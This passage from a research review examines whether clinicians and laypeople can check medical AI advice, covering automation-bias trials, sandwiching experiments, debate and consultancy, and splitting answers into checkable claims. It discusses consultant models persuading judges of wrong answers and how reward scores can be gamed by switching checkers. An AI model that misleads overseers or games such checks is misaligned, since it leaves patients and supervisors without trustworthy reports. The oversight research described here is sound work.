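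People sometimes accept advice they doubt. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. The article contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice but relied on it more when it was correct. The dermatologists may have had better grounds for refusing advice because they were specialists judging images in their own field.

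*Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an experiment in which physicians read chest X-rays with advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a radiologist. Wrong advice misled them under both labels, so some of this deference is not specific to AI. Having a second doctor check the first is therefore a weak safeguard if the second doctor sees the first one's answer before forming a view.

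Planted errors were far more common in these trials than a strong model's errors would be. Inspectors tend to miss rare targets, so the trials may overestimate how often doctors would catch a better model's mistakes.

### Few cases, complete facts and older models

The trials by Goh and colleagues and by Everett and colleagues used the same six vignettes. The model scored similarly in both, with a median of 92% in one trial and 89.5% in the other. This suggests the grading was reliable but adds little evidence about how the model would perform on other patients. Everett and colleagues could detect only differences of about ten points between their two ways of working, so the three-point advantage for seeing the model's answer first is too small to show which way is better.

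A vignette also gives the doctor and the model the same facts. This removes one of the best reasons to trust a doctor's correction, that the doctor has examined the patient or knows something missing from the model's input. CORA's physicians had no patient to examine, so their poor record as reviewers may not apply in a clinic. It is more likely to apply to doctors who label training data, since they also see only text.

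Some researchers have begun to test models' advice under more natural conditions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised study in which a voice-based system made suggestions while physicians questioned a simulated patient. The study still found a sign that physicians relied too much on the system.

The choice of models is a more serious limitation. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are well behind current systems, and Llama-4 Scout wasn't the strongest model Chanda and colleagues tried. CORA scored 93.0% on 2,207 dermatology questions when GPT-5 wrote the answers. If physicians had corrected GPT-5's wrong answers and overruled its right ones at the same rates as they did with Llama-4 Scout, they would have lowered its accuracy from 93% to about 86%, a larger loss than the five-point drop with that weaker model.

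Those rates might change as models improve. Doctors may trust a better model more and overrule it less, which would reduce the loss. They might also miss more of its errors, since the remaining ones could be subtler. None of these trials tested this directly by giving the same doctors both a weaker and a stronger model.

These trials also don't break down corrections by how much harm the errors would have done, so they can't show whether doctors mostly catch the dangerous ones.

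### Measures that improved checking

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way to tell doctors when to doubt a model's advice. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of them. To set their expectations, half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each case, the same half saw an accuracy rating with a traffic light, averaged from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other physicians, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

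This result is encouraging, but it isn't clear that the doctors became better at checking. The traffic light gave them the opinion of three more models, and they may have improved by deferring to it. A developer could get the same warning without a doctor. The trial also can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light, because doctors in the treatment group saw both.

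This method is particularly well suited to planted errors, because the three rating models had no part in making them. Models often share natural mistakes, as Kohli found when nine models were all wrong on the same 51 items, so the light could be green on such a mistake. The high error rate also helps, because a cue that makes doctors more suspicious can prevent many mistakes when half of the recommendations are wrong. If only one in twenty were wrong, the harm from false alarms could easily outweigh the benefit of the true ones.

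Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, varied what doctors were told about responsibility. Ninety-six Chinese physicians, in four groups of 24, diagnosed ten cases adapted from licensing-exam questions. They then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons, and could revise their own diagnosis if the two differed.

| What the system told physicians about responsibility | Final accuracy |
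|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the standard procedure | 59.2% |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Physician and AI share responsibility equally | 49.6% |
| Reminders of responsibility when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% |

The reminders raised accuracy by 12.5 points over the control group, with an interval from 4.3 to 20.7. Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no measurable difference, which is a problem for hospitals that rely on legal liability to keep doctors alert.

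How the reminders worked is unclear. Physicians who got them changed their diagnoses more often than the control group did, so they may have improved by accepting more of GPT-5.2's advice rather than by examining it better. But the physicians who shared responsibility equally also changed their diagnoses more often, and they ended with the lowest accuracy. The trial had no model-alone condition, which could have helped explain the difference. The reminders also couldn't help when physician and model made the same mistake, because the system moved straight to the next case whenever they agreed.

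Explanations have had mixed effects. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and others in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. The form of the explanation may matter more than its presence. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports on a 2026 study by Spitzer and others in which radiologists did best when the model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a format more familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Doctors can compare each step of the reasoning with the scan, whereas a list gives them several plausible names to choose from.

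## Experiments in which people judge a model that knows more than they do

Radiologists can check a model's reasoning against the scan, but people who know much less than a model can't check it this way. Researchers have tested whether these people can still get reliable answers, because improving models may put doctors in the same position.

### How a sandwiching experiment works

Bowman and colleagues turned Cotra's idea of sandwiching into a repeatable procedure. The experts take no part until the end, when they check what the less expert participants have achieved.

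If the task is medical advice, the participants are laypeople. They can question the model, reword their prompts or train it further, and they stop once they are convinced its advice is sound. Clinicians then review the advice and compare it with advice from a model they supervised themselves. If the laypeople's model does worse, the researchers change the supervision method and start again.

The goal is a method that works at the first attempt without correction from experts, because nobody could correct a model that knew more than every expert. Participants therefore have to get good answers and recognise when the answers are good enough to stop.

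### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues left out two parts of this design in their experiment. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One task used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. The other asked about a 5,000-word story and had a five-minute limit, which was too short to read it. Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with the help of an Anthropic chatbot and another 100 on their own.

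| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone (average) | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, by weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model (average) | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, by weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Individuals who used the model scored about 10 points higher than the model alone. The largest gain over unaided people was 36 points, for the combined answers to the story questions.

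The table covers four people per task because Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth who had beaten the model working alone. The excluded scores were 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories. Excluding these people makes sense in a study of people who know less than the model, but it also removes those least likely to benefit from its help.

Participants found several ways to test the chatbot. They asked it for individual facts before asking for an answer, put each option to it as a separate true-or-false question, and restarted the conversation to see whether its answer changed. These methods look like they could work for supervising a stronger model.

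However, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues suggest in *Confirmation bias* (2025) that participants simply answered the exam questions they knew and deferred to the model on the others, which could explain the exam results. When they reanalysed the data, they found that participants who sent the chatbot more than one message about a question were less likely to get it right. This doesn't show that questioning the model was useless, because participants may have sent more messages about harder questions.

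A rough calculation supports their suggestion. Someone who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 57% on four-option questions, as these participants did alone. The model also scored 57% when asked each question directly. If it did equally well on the questions that person didn't know, copying its answers to those would raise the person's score to about 76%, almost exactly what participants achieved with the model. The close match may be luck, but the calculation shows that participants could have reached their score without any skill at catching the model's mistakes. With a model that was right 95% of the time, the same person's knowledge would add about 2 points to the model's score, compared with 18 here, and a layperson asking about warfarin may have no such knowledge.

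The experiment leaves the original question about medical advice mostly untested. No clinician reviewed the results, and nobody had to decide whether a paragraph of advice was complete or safe. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could find out which strategies worked. They learned little from this feedback, as their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the task. But it meant they didn't have to judge for themselves when a method had become reliable, which is the hardest part of sandwiching. They would probably have judged this badly, since their combined vote on an exam question was right only 81% of the time when it was as confident as the scale allowed.

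### Consultancy and debate over one medical claim

Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study had to think of their own questions for the model. Consultancy and debate give the conversation more structure. In either one, a layperson might have to judge whether the man on warfarin can safely take metronidazole.

In a consultancy, one model defends an answer and the judge questions it. A model assigned to defend "yes" might say that dentists often prescribe metronidazole, that the course lasts only a few days, and that a guideline recommends the drug for gum abscesses. The judge may ask about side effects and get a reassuring reply. Everything the model says could be true, and a judge who has never heard of the interaction won't know to ask about it.

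In a debate, a second model argues for "no". It can point out the bleeding risk and that the guideline doesn't cover patients on blood thinners. The judge can then see whether the first model answers this objection or changes the subject. When Irving and others proposed debate in 2018, they hoped that defending a falsehood would be harder than exposing one. Debate also makes the judge's task easier, because judging an objection someone else has raised is easier than thinking of the right one.

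In most consultancy experiments, researchers assign the model an answer to defend, and that answer is wrong about half the time. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues explain that this simulates a worst case, in which human feedback can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to defend, which is closer to ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues note that a person who reviews one model's answer and asks follow-up questions is taking part in a kind of consultancy.

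### COVID-19 claims and prior beliefs

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing debate on health questions. It used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Someone who correctly believes that masks work could easily get this claim wrong.

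The researchers screened 650 people and chose 68, half with mainstream views of COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged a claim true or false, took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and then judged it again. The models had reference sources to cite. The study included 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
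|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both among people with mainstream views and among sceptics. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that people with mainstream views scored 15 points higher after debate than after consultancy, but about half of that gap arose because consultancy made them less accurate. Among sceptics the gap was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

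The losses came from consultants who misled participants. In 76 consultancy sessions, a participant with mainstream views started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. The participant kept the right answer in only 39.5% of these sessions. Sceptics kept it in 60.9% of such sessions, perhaps because they distrusted the consultant more. Participants with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of all consultancy sessions and 8.6% of all debate sessions.

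Doctors also bring strong beliefs to a medical question, and most of those beliefs are mainstream and correct. The study gives some evidence that hearing both sides would protect them from a persuasive wrong answer. However, a final accuracy of 70% is low for supervising medical advice.

### When the model is usually right

Recchia and colleagues tested a situation more like checking a good medical model. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. The questions were about surgery, contract law, evidence law and the invented language Lojban, and each had two possible answers. The model's own answers were right 75% of the time.

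In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, one of which GPT-3.5 had got wrong. All the participants could chat with the model, and half first read its arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the chat to 71% after it, which was significantly lower than the model's 75%. Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the researchers found no significant effect of the arguments on overall improvement.

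Participants correctly answered 72 (38%) of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, but in 20 of those cases the chatbot had switched to the right answer during the conversation. The overall score implies that participants also gave wrong answers to about 18% of the questions the model had got right. If a model is 75% accurate, a reviewer who corrects 38% of its errors can overrule only about 12.5% of its right answers before the review lowers overall accuracy. Dermatology doctors had the same problem with CORA, although the participants here were mostly laypeople.

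Participants who had read both arguments were more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, so the arguments seemed to help where help was most needed. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis in advance, but the result fits the purpose of debate.

The second study gave people more time and better tools. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received guiding questions from GPT-4. They scored 73%, compared with 74% for those who only read the answer. Experts had judged only about 40% of the guiding questions likely to help, so better guidance might have worked.

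Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing research, even when those answers were wrong and even when participants earned a bonus for being right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Participants who found support for any of the model's claims may have counted it as support for the conclusion. CORA's citations may have misled doctors in a similar way.

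Ten other people researched the same questions without any AI and averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Another two scored 50% and 58%. With scores this varied, a group of ten is too small to show that people do better without the model's answer. The range suggests that research skill varies a great deal and that developers might gain more from finding the best researchers than from giving everyone the same guidance.

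### A larger experiment in 2026

The October 2026 paper *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues, reports more favourable results for debate. Its experiments involved 507 people and covered ten scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know much about, such as mirror life. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy, and Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments.

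Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. With consultancy, accuracy was about the same before (51.3%) and after (48.8%). Combining the answers of small groups after a debate, with more weight given to confident people, brought accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further.

The gain is less impressive than it looks. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group, so the 95% interval for their final accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. They also started well below 50%, so if some of their first answers were unlucky guesses, guessing again would have raised the score even without a debate. With groups of this size, chance could also explain the 9-point difference between the final scores after debate and consultancy. The experiment is decent evidence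 that debate moves people towards the truth, but weak evidence about how much better it is than consultancy.

Carro and colleagues also used language models as judges, without giving them any false beliefs:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
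| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Most of the model judges already knew the answers, so debate could not help them much. The small Gemma model may have been too weak to evaluate arguments from a much stronger model.

Every model judge was more accurate before the debate than people were after it, so the contrast in the paper's title doesn't justify preferring human judges on these questions. People improved more partly because they had more to learn. The case for human judges would be stronger on questions the models got wrong, but the table doesn't report those separately.

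### How the baseline changes the verdict

The results of these studies seem to conflict on whether giving people both sides of an argument helps. Much of the conflict comes from what each study compared this with.

| Study | Method tested | Judges' final accuracy | Assigned consultancy | Open consultancy | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 70% | 60% | – | – |
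| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 58% | 49% | – | – |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | Arguments for both answers | 73% | – | 69% | 75% |
| Recchia and colleagues, second study | Guided research | 73% | – | 74% | 75% |

An assigned consultant is wrong about half the time, so anyone who trusts it does badly. An open consultant that is right 75% of the time is much harder to beat, because a person can score 75% by always agreeing with it.

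The counts published by Rahman and colleagues allow an estimate of how much this matters. After a consultancy, their judges were right in 84% of sessions where the consultant had defended the right answer and 37% of those where it had defended the wrong one. If judges always responded this way, their accuracy would depend on how often the consultant was right:

| How often the model's favoured answer is right | Always agree with the model | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
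|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 61% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 75% | 75% | 72% | 70% |
| 90% | 90% | 79% | 70% |

Debate does much better when the model is right half the time. The methods do equally well when it is right 70% of the time, and above that, judges would be most accurate if they always agreed with the model. This estimate optimistically assumes that a better model's mistakes would be as easy to spot as an assigned consultant's. In experiments with model judges, Kenton and colleagues found that open consultants' mistakes fooled judges more often than assigned consultants' did, probably because a model tends to be wrong about harder questions.

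Carro and colleagues don't report how often Claude Opus 4.5 would have been right if asked directly. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, was right 85% of the time before any debate. Someone who copied Opus's answers would therefore almost certainly have scored far above the 58% that people reached by judging its debates. Debate could help people, as Carro and colleagues found, and still leave them less accurate than if they had trusted the model, as the results of Recchia and colleagues would suggest.

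A supervisor's main job is to catch the model's mistakes, so overall accuracy isn't the only measure that matters. Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater defends the model's favoured answer and another opposes it. Debate made judges much better at rejecting wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting right ones. When the model is usually right, the small loss affects many more answers than the large gain, so overall accuracy may not improve.

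Debate might therefore be more useful for choosing which answers a specialist should check than for replacing the model's answers. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and a judge who has read a debate correctly classifies 70% of the correct answers and 70% of the wrong ones. Following the judge's verdicts would lower accuracy from 95% to 70%. If a specialist instead reviewed the answers the judge rejected, they would check 320 answers and could find 35 of the 50 mistakes, compared with about 16 in a random sample of the same size. No study has tested this use of debate with medical answers, and judges may well do worse on a strong model's mistakes.

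To test whether a full debate helps more than a single objection, researchers need a different comparison. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) includes conditions in which a model judge sees only the question, only the proposed answer, or the answer with a critic's opening objection. If the opening objection accounts for most of the benefit, a developer can skip the later rounds. Carro and colleagues report that debate helped in this experiment only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is encouraging for laypeople judging a medical model that knows more than they do, but debate doesn't help when the debaters share the judge's mistake.

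### From two known answers to medical advice

The judges in these experiments were mostly laypeople. Sixteen of the 116 people in the second study by Recchia and colleagues had studied or worked in medicine. The researchers found no significant effect of this experience on accuracy, but three-quarters of the questions were not about medicine.

Nobody appears to have published a debate experiment in which clinicians were the judges. Existing medical debate systems use models as judges. In *BLUEmed* (2026), two models argue over whether a clinical note contains an error, one using WebMD as its reference and the other using material from the Mayo Clinic. If they disagree after the first round, they argue again, and a third model then decides without seeing the note. In *Thinking Like a Clinician* (2026), a single model writes the arguments for and against a diagnosis and then gives the verdict.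 Such systems may improve diagnoses, but they provide no evidence about whether a doctor could supervise a more knowledgeable model by judging its debates.

It is hard to predict how doctors would do as judges. They know enough to reject many false statements that would fool a layperson, and they could check a cited guideline faster. But they would learn less from an argument about something they already know. Debate would probably help most where a generalist can follow a specialist's argument but couldn't have produced it, such as the argument for testing the man's blood early instead of cutting his warfarin dose.

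A bigger obstacle is that each question had two answers, one of them right, and the researchers knew which. In medicine, if one debater argues for cutting the warfarin dose in advance and the other for keeping it and testing early, both could be defending acceptable care. The judge still has to choose a winner, and may only be choosing the model that argued better. A developer who treated the losing answer as wrong would be teaching the model a distinction that competent doctors don't make.

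Clinicians could instead judge whether each answer is acceptable, which would avoid forcing a choice, but they often disagree about that too. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), two board-certified clinicians marked the same 100 answers to questions about health records. One accepted 26% as correct and the other 13%. The sample contained extra borderline cases, so this exaggerates how often they would normally disagree. One disputed answer named only one of the five cancer screenings the patient needed. The lenient clinician gave credit for the one it named, and the strict clinician failed it for omitting the other four. A debate could ensure that both clinicians noticed the omission, but they would still have to agree on how much it mattered.

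One of debate's main advantages in medicine could be that it exposes omissions, since each debater can improve its chance of winning by pointing out what the other left out. But current models may not notice omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues found that model graders could detect added or altered content in clinical notes but were little better than chance at telling an intact note from one with a fact removed. Debaters may do better because they search for faults in a particular answer, but if both are copies of a model that never learned about a drug interaction, neither can warn the judge about it.

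Experiments that assign the sides can hide this weakness, because the researchers know the right answer and always have one debater defend it. When a medical model is mistaken, the debater assigned the right answer may be arguing for something the model would reject, and may argue badly. A realistic test would therefore need questions that the model gets wrong on its own. Generalist physicians could judge the debates and specialists could check their verdicts, as in the original sandwiching design. The researchers would also need to report how often the model's own answers were right, so that readers could see whether the physicians did better than they would have by always accepting the model's answer.

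## Splitting a medical question into parts that can be checked

In decomposition, the judge checks each part of an answer separately instead of giving one verdict on the whole answer, as in a debate. Someone who can't judge a whole answer may be able to judge its parts, and if the parts are right and fit together, the answer should be right too.

In an invented case, an 81-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart and cause strokes. She took apixaban, an anticoagulant (a drug that makes blood clot less easily), until a stomach ulcer bled badly three weeks ago. Her kidneys work poorly, so the drug leaves her body slowly. Her doctor, a generalist, asks a model whether she should restart it. The model says yes, and its answer contains four kinds of claim:

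| Kind of claim | Examples from the answer |
|---|---|
| Facts about the patient | She weighs 58 kg, has high blood pressure and has a creatinine level of 1.6 mg/dL |
| Calculations | Her creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is about 25 ml a minute, and her stroke-risk score is 4 |
| Guideline statements | Guidelines recommend an anticoagulant for most women with this score |
| The final weighing | Her risk of a stroke now matters more than her risk of another bleed |

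Anyone with access to her record can confirm her weight. Anyone with a calculator can redo the clearance, using a standard formula that combines age, weight, creatinine and a factor for women:

$$\frac{(140-81)\times 58}{72\times 1.6}\times 0.85 \approx 25$$

A guideline statement takes longer to check, but a reviewer can compare it with the guideline itself. The final weighing is harder to verify because the reviewer has no record, formula or guideline page to compare it with.

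### How Med-PaLM 2 used its own claims

Singhal and colleagues used decomposition without a human checker. Med-PaLM 2 answered the 20 bedside questions with a procedure they call chain of retrieval:

1. The model writes a first answer without searching.
2. It splits that answer into separate claims.
3. It writes search queries for checking the claims.
4. A Google search finds relevant studies and websites.
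5. The model summarises each document.
6. It writes a final answer from the question and the summaries.

In step 6, the model isn't given its first answer. Singhal and colleagues found this important because the model could otherwise anchor on that answer. If it first answered that the woman should restart apixaban after a week, it might interpret the summaries as evidence for that, even if they supported waiting longer.

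The model uses the claims only to decide what to search for, and never marks them true or false as a person checking each claim would. The final answer can also contain new claims that nobody has checked. Because the searches start from the first answer, the model may never look up something that answer left out, such as whether the woman takes ibuprofen, which can cause ulcers. The procedure may well produce better answers, but a supervisor still has to judge each one as a whole. The bedside pilot can't show how much the procedure helped, because it included no answers that Med-PaLM 2 wrote without the procedure.

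### How well models check single claims

Other systems give a verdict on every claim. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (2026), Vladika, Domres and colleagues had GPT-4o split answers, mostly about cancer, into a median of seven facts each. GPT-4o then marked each fact true or false against guideline passages and rewrote the false ones. In *VeriFact* (2025), Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues compared statements in hospital summaries with the patient's record.

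A third approach compares a model's statements with the sources it cites. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a system called SourceCheckup to do this and found that 50% to 90% of models' responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. An earlier version of the paper, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), compared the system's verdicts with doctors'. *MedProbeBench* (2026) reports a similar comparison for 200 pairs of claims and references.

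| Study | What the model checked claims against | Agreement with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | The patient's record | Up to 92.7% with a clinician consensus |
| *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* | Cited web sources | 88% with a panel of doctors |
| *MedProbeBench* | Cited references | Kappa of 0.79 with the majority of three senior experts |
| Vladika and colleagues | Guideline passages | Caught 46–78% of the facts that human checkers judged false, and passed 96–100% of those they judged true |

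Chung and colleagues suggest that their system checks facts better than the average clinician, whose highest agreement with another clinician was 88.5%. According to Stanford HAI, SourceCheckup's model also agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with each other. As with MedHELM's jury, comparing the model with a consensus but the doctors with each other favours the model. Chung and colleagues' figures also come from different tasks. The 88.5% is for smaller claims, on which the system reached 88.8%. The system reached 92.7% on whole sentences, on which clinicians agreed with each other 84.7% of the time.

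Clinicians also agree much less about doubtful claims than their high overall agreement suggests. In the study by Chung and colleagues, three clinicians marked each of the 13,290 statements. Where at least one of them thought the record did not support a statement, agreement fell to between 31% and 34%, roughly the figure three raters produce when one disagrees with the other two. The clinicians agreed about statements that were clearly supported, but an overseer mostly needs help with the others.

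Agreement is also poor on claims that researchers didn't choose for being easy to check. In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked five clinical experts to judge health claims from Reddit using ten trial abstracts per claim. Even after the group had discussed its disagreements and refined the instructions over several meetings, kappa for whether the evidence supported a claim was only 0.12 in the final round. That round covered just five claims, and all five experts gave the same label to three of them, so the kappa makes the disagreement look worse than it was. But for those three claims, they agreed that none of the abstracts was relevant. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), two biotech students and two model judges marked 100 answers about biomedical claims, including many difficult cases, and the four agreed poorly on every part of the rubric.

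Some claims will never be tested directly in a trial. Joseph and colleagues mention a patient who asked whether grapefruit interferes with two epilepsy drugs, which no trial had tested. Trials of anticoagulants usually exclude people who have recently had a serious bleed, so the woman's doctor may find good evidence about her heart rhythm and about her ulcer, but little about patients with both.

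### Mistakes in the splitting itself

A checker can also get the wrong result because the model has split the answer badly. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) shows how a claim can lose its condition. "Restart apixaban in two weeks if the ulcer has healed" might become "restart apixaban in two weeks", which is more dangerous advice. In an example from Chung and colleagues, a summary listed several tests and then several diseases that the tests had ruled out. The model turned this into a claim that an ultrasound of the heart had shown no infection around the eyes.

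Huang and colleagues used three answers to patients' questions to compare ways of splitting an answer into claims. A method developed for biographies produced 75 claims, of which only 14 were valid. Their own method, with instructions written for medical answers, produced 39 claims, of which 28 were valid. A third method produced only ten claims, of which nine were valid, but it avoided invalid claims largely by leaving out most of the answers' content. Three answers are a small sample, but the methods also produced very different numbers of claims across the full set of 300.

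The score also depended on the checker. The same claims from the same answers scored 63% when a model compared them with medical literature, 70% when GPT-4o used its own knowledge, and 95% when a medical model used its own knowledge. Huang and colleagues recommend against relying on a single score. A developer who rewarded a model for its share of verified claims could raise the reward just by changing the checker.

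Splitting may also help strong models less than weak ones. Vladika and colleagues compared their splitting method with asking a model to criticise and revise its whole answer. On a benchmark graded by GPT-4o, splitting raised GPT-4o's own score from 25.4 to 26.5, while revising the whole answer raised it to 28.3. For a small Llama model, splitting added 4.4 points and revision added only 0.8. Splitting did best on 40 real cancer cases, where one medically trained scientist, supervised by a physician, judged that it improved half of the answers and made 7.5% worse.

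### A supported claim and a true claim

A claim can be true even if its citation doesn't support it. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 222 questions from heart and diabetes guidelines, requiring an exact quotation after every claim. The best models fully supported 72% to 78% of their claims. Claude Opus 5 attached accurate quotations to 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the figure rose to 85.1%. Most of the unsupported claims had good evidence in the guidelines that the model hadn't quoted, so a checker rejecting them all would have discarded many correct statements.

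Exam questions give a similar result. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 did at least as well as senior trainees on an orthopaedic exam, but it invented or misrepresented a third of its references. It did so even when its answer was correct and its reasoning sound.

A citation can also appear to support a false claim, and Chanda and colleagues found that this often led doctors to abandon a correct answer. That makes a trial by Adams, Marx and colleagues harder to interpret. They collected 7,476 trust ratings from 356 clinicians and found that splitting treatment advice into claims linked to guidelines greatly increased trust. This is only an improvement if clinicians trust good advice more than bad advice, which trust ratings alone can't show.

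### Where finding and using evidence fails

Most of these systems depend on finding the right evidence. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) examined each stage of that process. Eighteen medical experts made 80,482 judgements about 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of a licensing exam. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered each question with and without a search of the medical literature. Each question had a list of essential facts taken from an expert's answer.

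The search often missed the essential facts. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages contained any of them, and for 31% of questions none did. The models also chose poorly among the retrieved passages. Fewer than half of those they cited were relevant. GPT-4o cited 48.5% of the relevant passages available to it, and Llama cited 27.4%.

| Share of the essential facts | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
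| In the 16 retrieved passages | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| In the passages the model cited | 30.6% | 22.1% |

Answers got slightly worse with the search. The share of factual responses from GPT-4o fell from 68% to 62%. The models also left out facts they had included without the search. When the search missed an essential fact, Llama included that fact 39.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% without the search. The model may have used the passages as a guide to what the answer should cover. If a search on the woman's case returned ten passages about stroke and none about ulcers, the answer could leave out a warning the model would otherwise have given.

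Better search queries and a filter for irrelevant passages fixed part of the problem. All nine models that Kim and colleagues tested scored higher on exam questions with both changes than with the ordinary search, but the two strongest did no better than they had without searching. For models like these, retrieved evidence may be useful mainly because it gives a person something to check, which makes poor citation a more serious fault.

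### From ten verdicts to one

Suppose the answer about apixaban contains ten claims and the doctor judges each one correctly 95% of the time. If her mistakes are independent, she judges all ten correctly about 60% of the time (0.95^10). If her mistakes tend to fall on the same answers, the figure is higher, up to 95%. To reach 95% with independent mistakes, she would have to judge each claim correctly about 99.5% of the time.

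The models' own errors add up in the same way. In the study by Kim and colleagues, more than 95% of GPT-4o's statements that cited a retrieved passage were factual, but only 62% of its full responses were.

This is a serious problem if the doctor rejects an answer whenever one claim looks wrong, because she would reject 40% of entirely correct answers. It matters less if she passes the suspicious claims to a specialist. Suppose 1,000 answers contain ten claims each, and 50 of the answers contain one false claim. She would flag about 545 of the 10,000 claims, including 47 or 48 of the 50 false ones, and the specialist could then judge those short claims instead of reading 1,000 answers.

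That calculation assumes the checker is equally good at recognising true and false claims. In tests by Vladika and colleagues, GPT-4o rarely flagged a true fact but missed between 22% and 54% of the false ones. At those rates, the specialist would see between 23 and 39 of the 50 false claims.

Some claims also matter more than others. If the woman didn't have high blood pressure, her stroke score would drop from 4 to 3 and the advice would probably stay the same, but if her ulcer were still bleeding, the advice would be dangerous. A doctor with limited time should start with the claims that would change the decision if they were wrong, though identifying them takes some expertise.

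### What separate checks leave out

An answer can pass every check and still be bad because of what it leaves out. Chung and colleagues and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their systems can't detect omissions. For example, some people with atrial fibrillation who can't safely take an anticoagulant can have a procedure that closes off the part of the heart where most clots form. If the answer doesn't mention this procedure, the doctor has no claim about it to check. Kim and colleagues could measure omissions only because they had a list of 1,924 essential facts. Much like a rubric, such a list divides the marking into parts, and someone with the right expertise has to write it.

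Separate checks can also miss how facts combine. The usual dose of apixaban for atrial fibrillation is 5 mg twice a day. Doctors normally halve it for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kg or less, and having a creatinine level of 1.5 mg/dL or more. The woman meets all three. If the answer gives her age, weight, creatinine level and the usual dose, each claim is true, but a checker who sees them one at a time has no reason to notice that the dose is twice what she should take.

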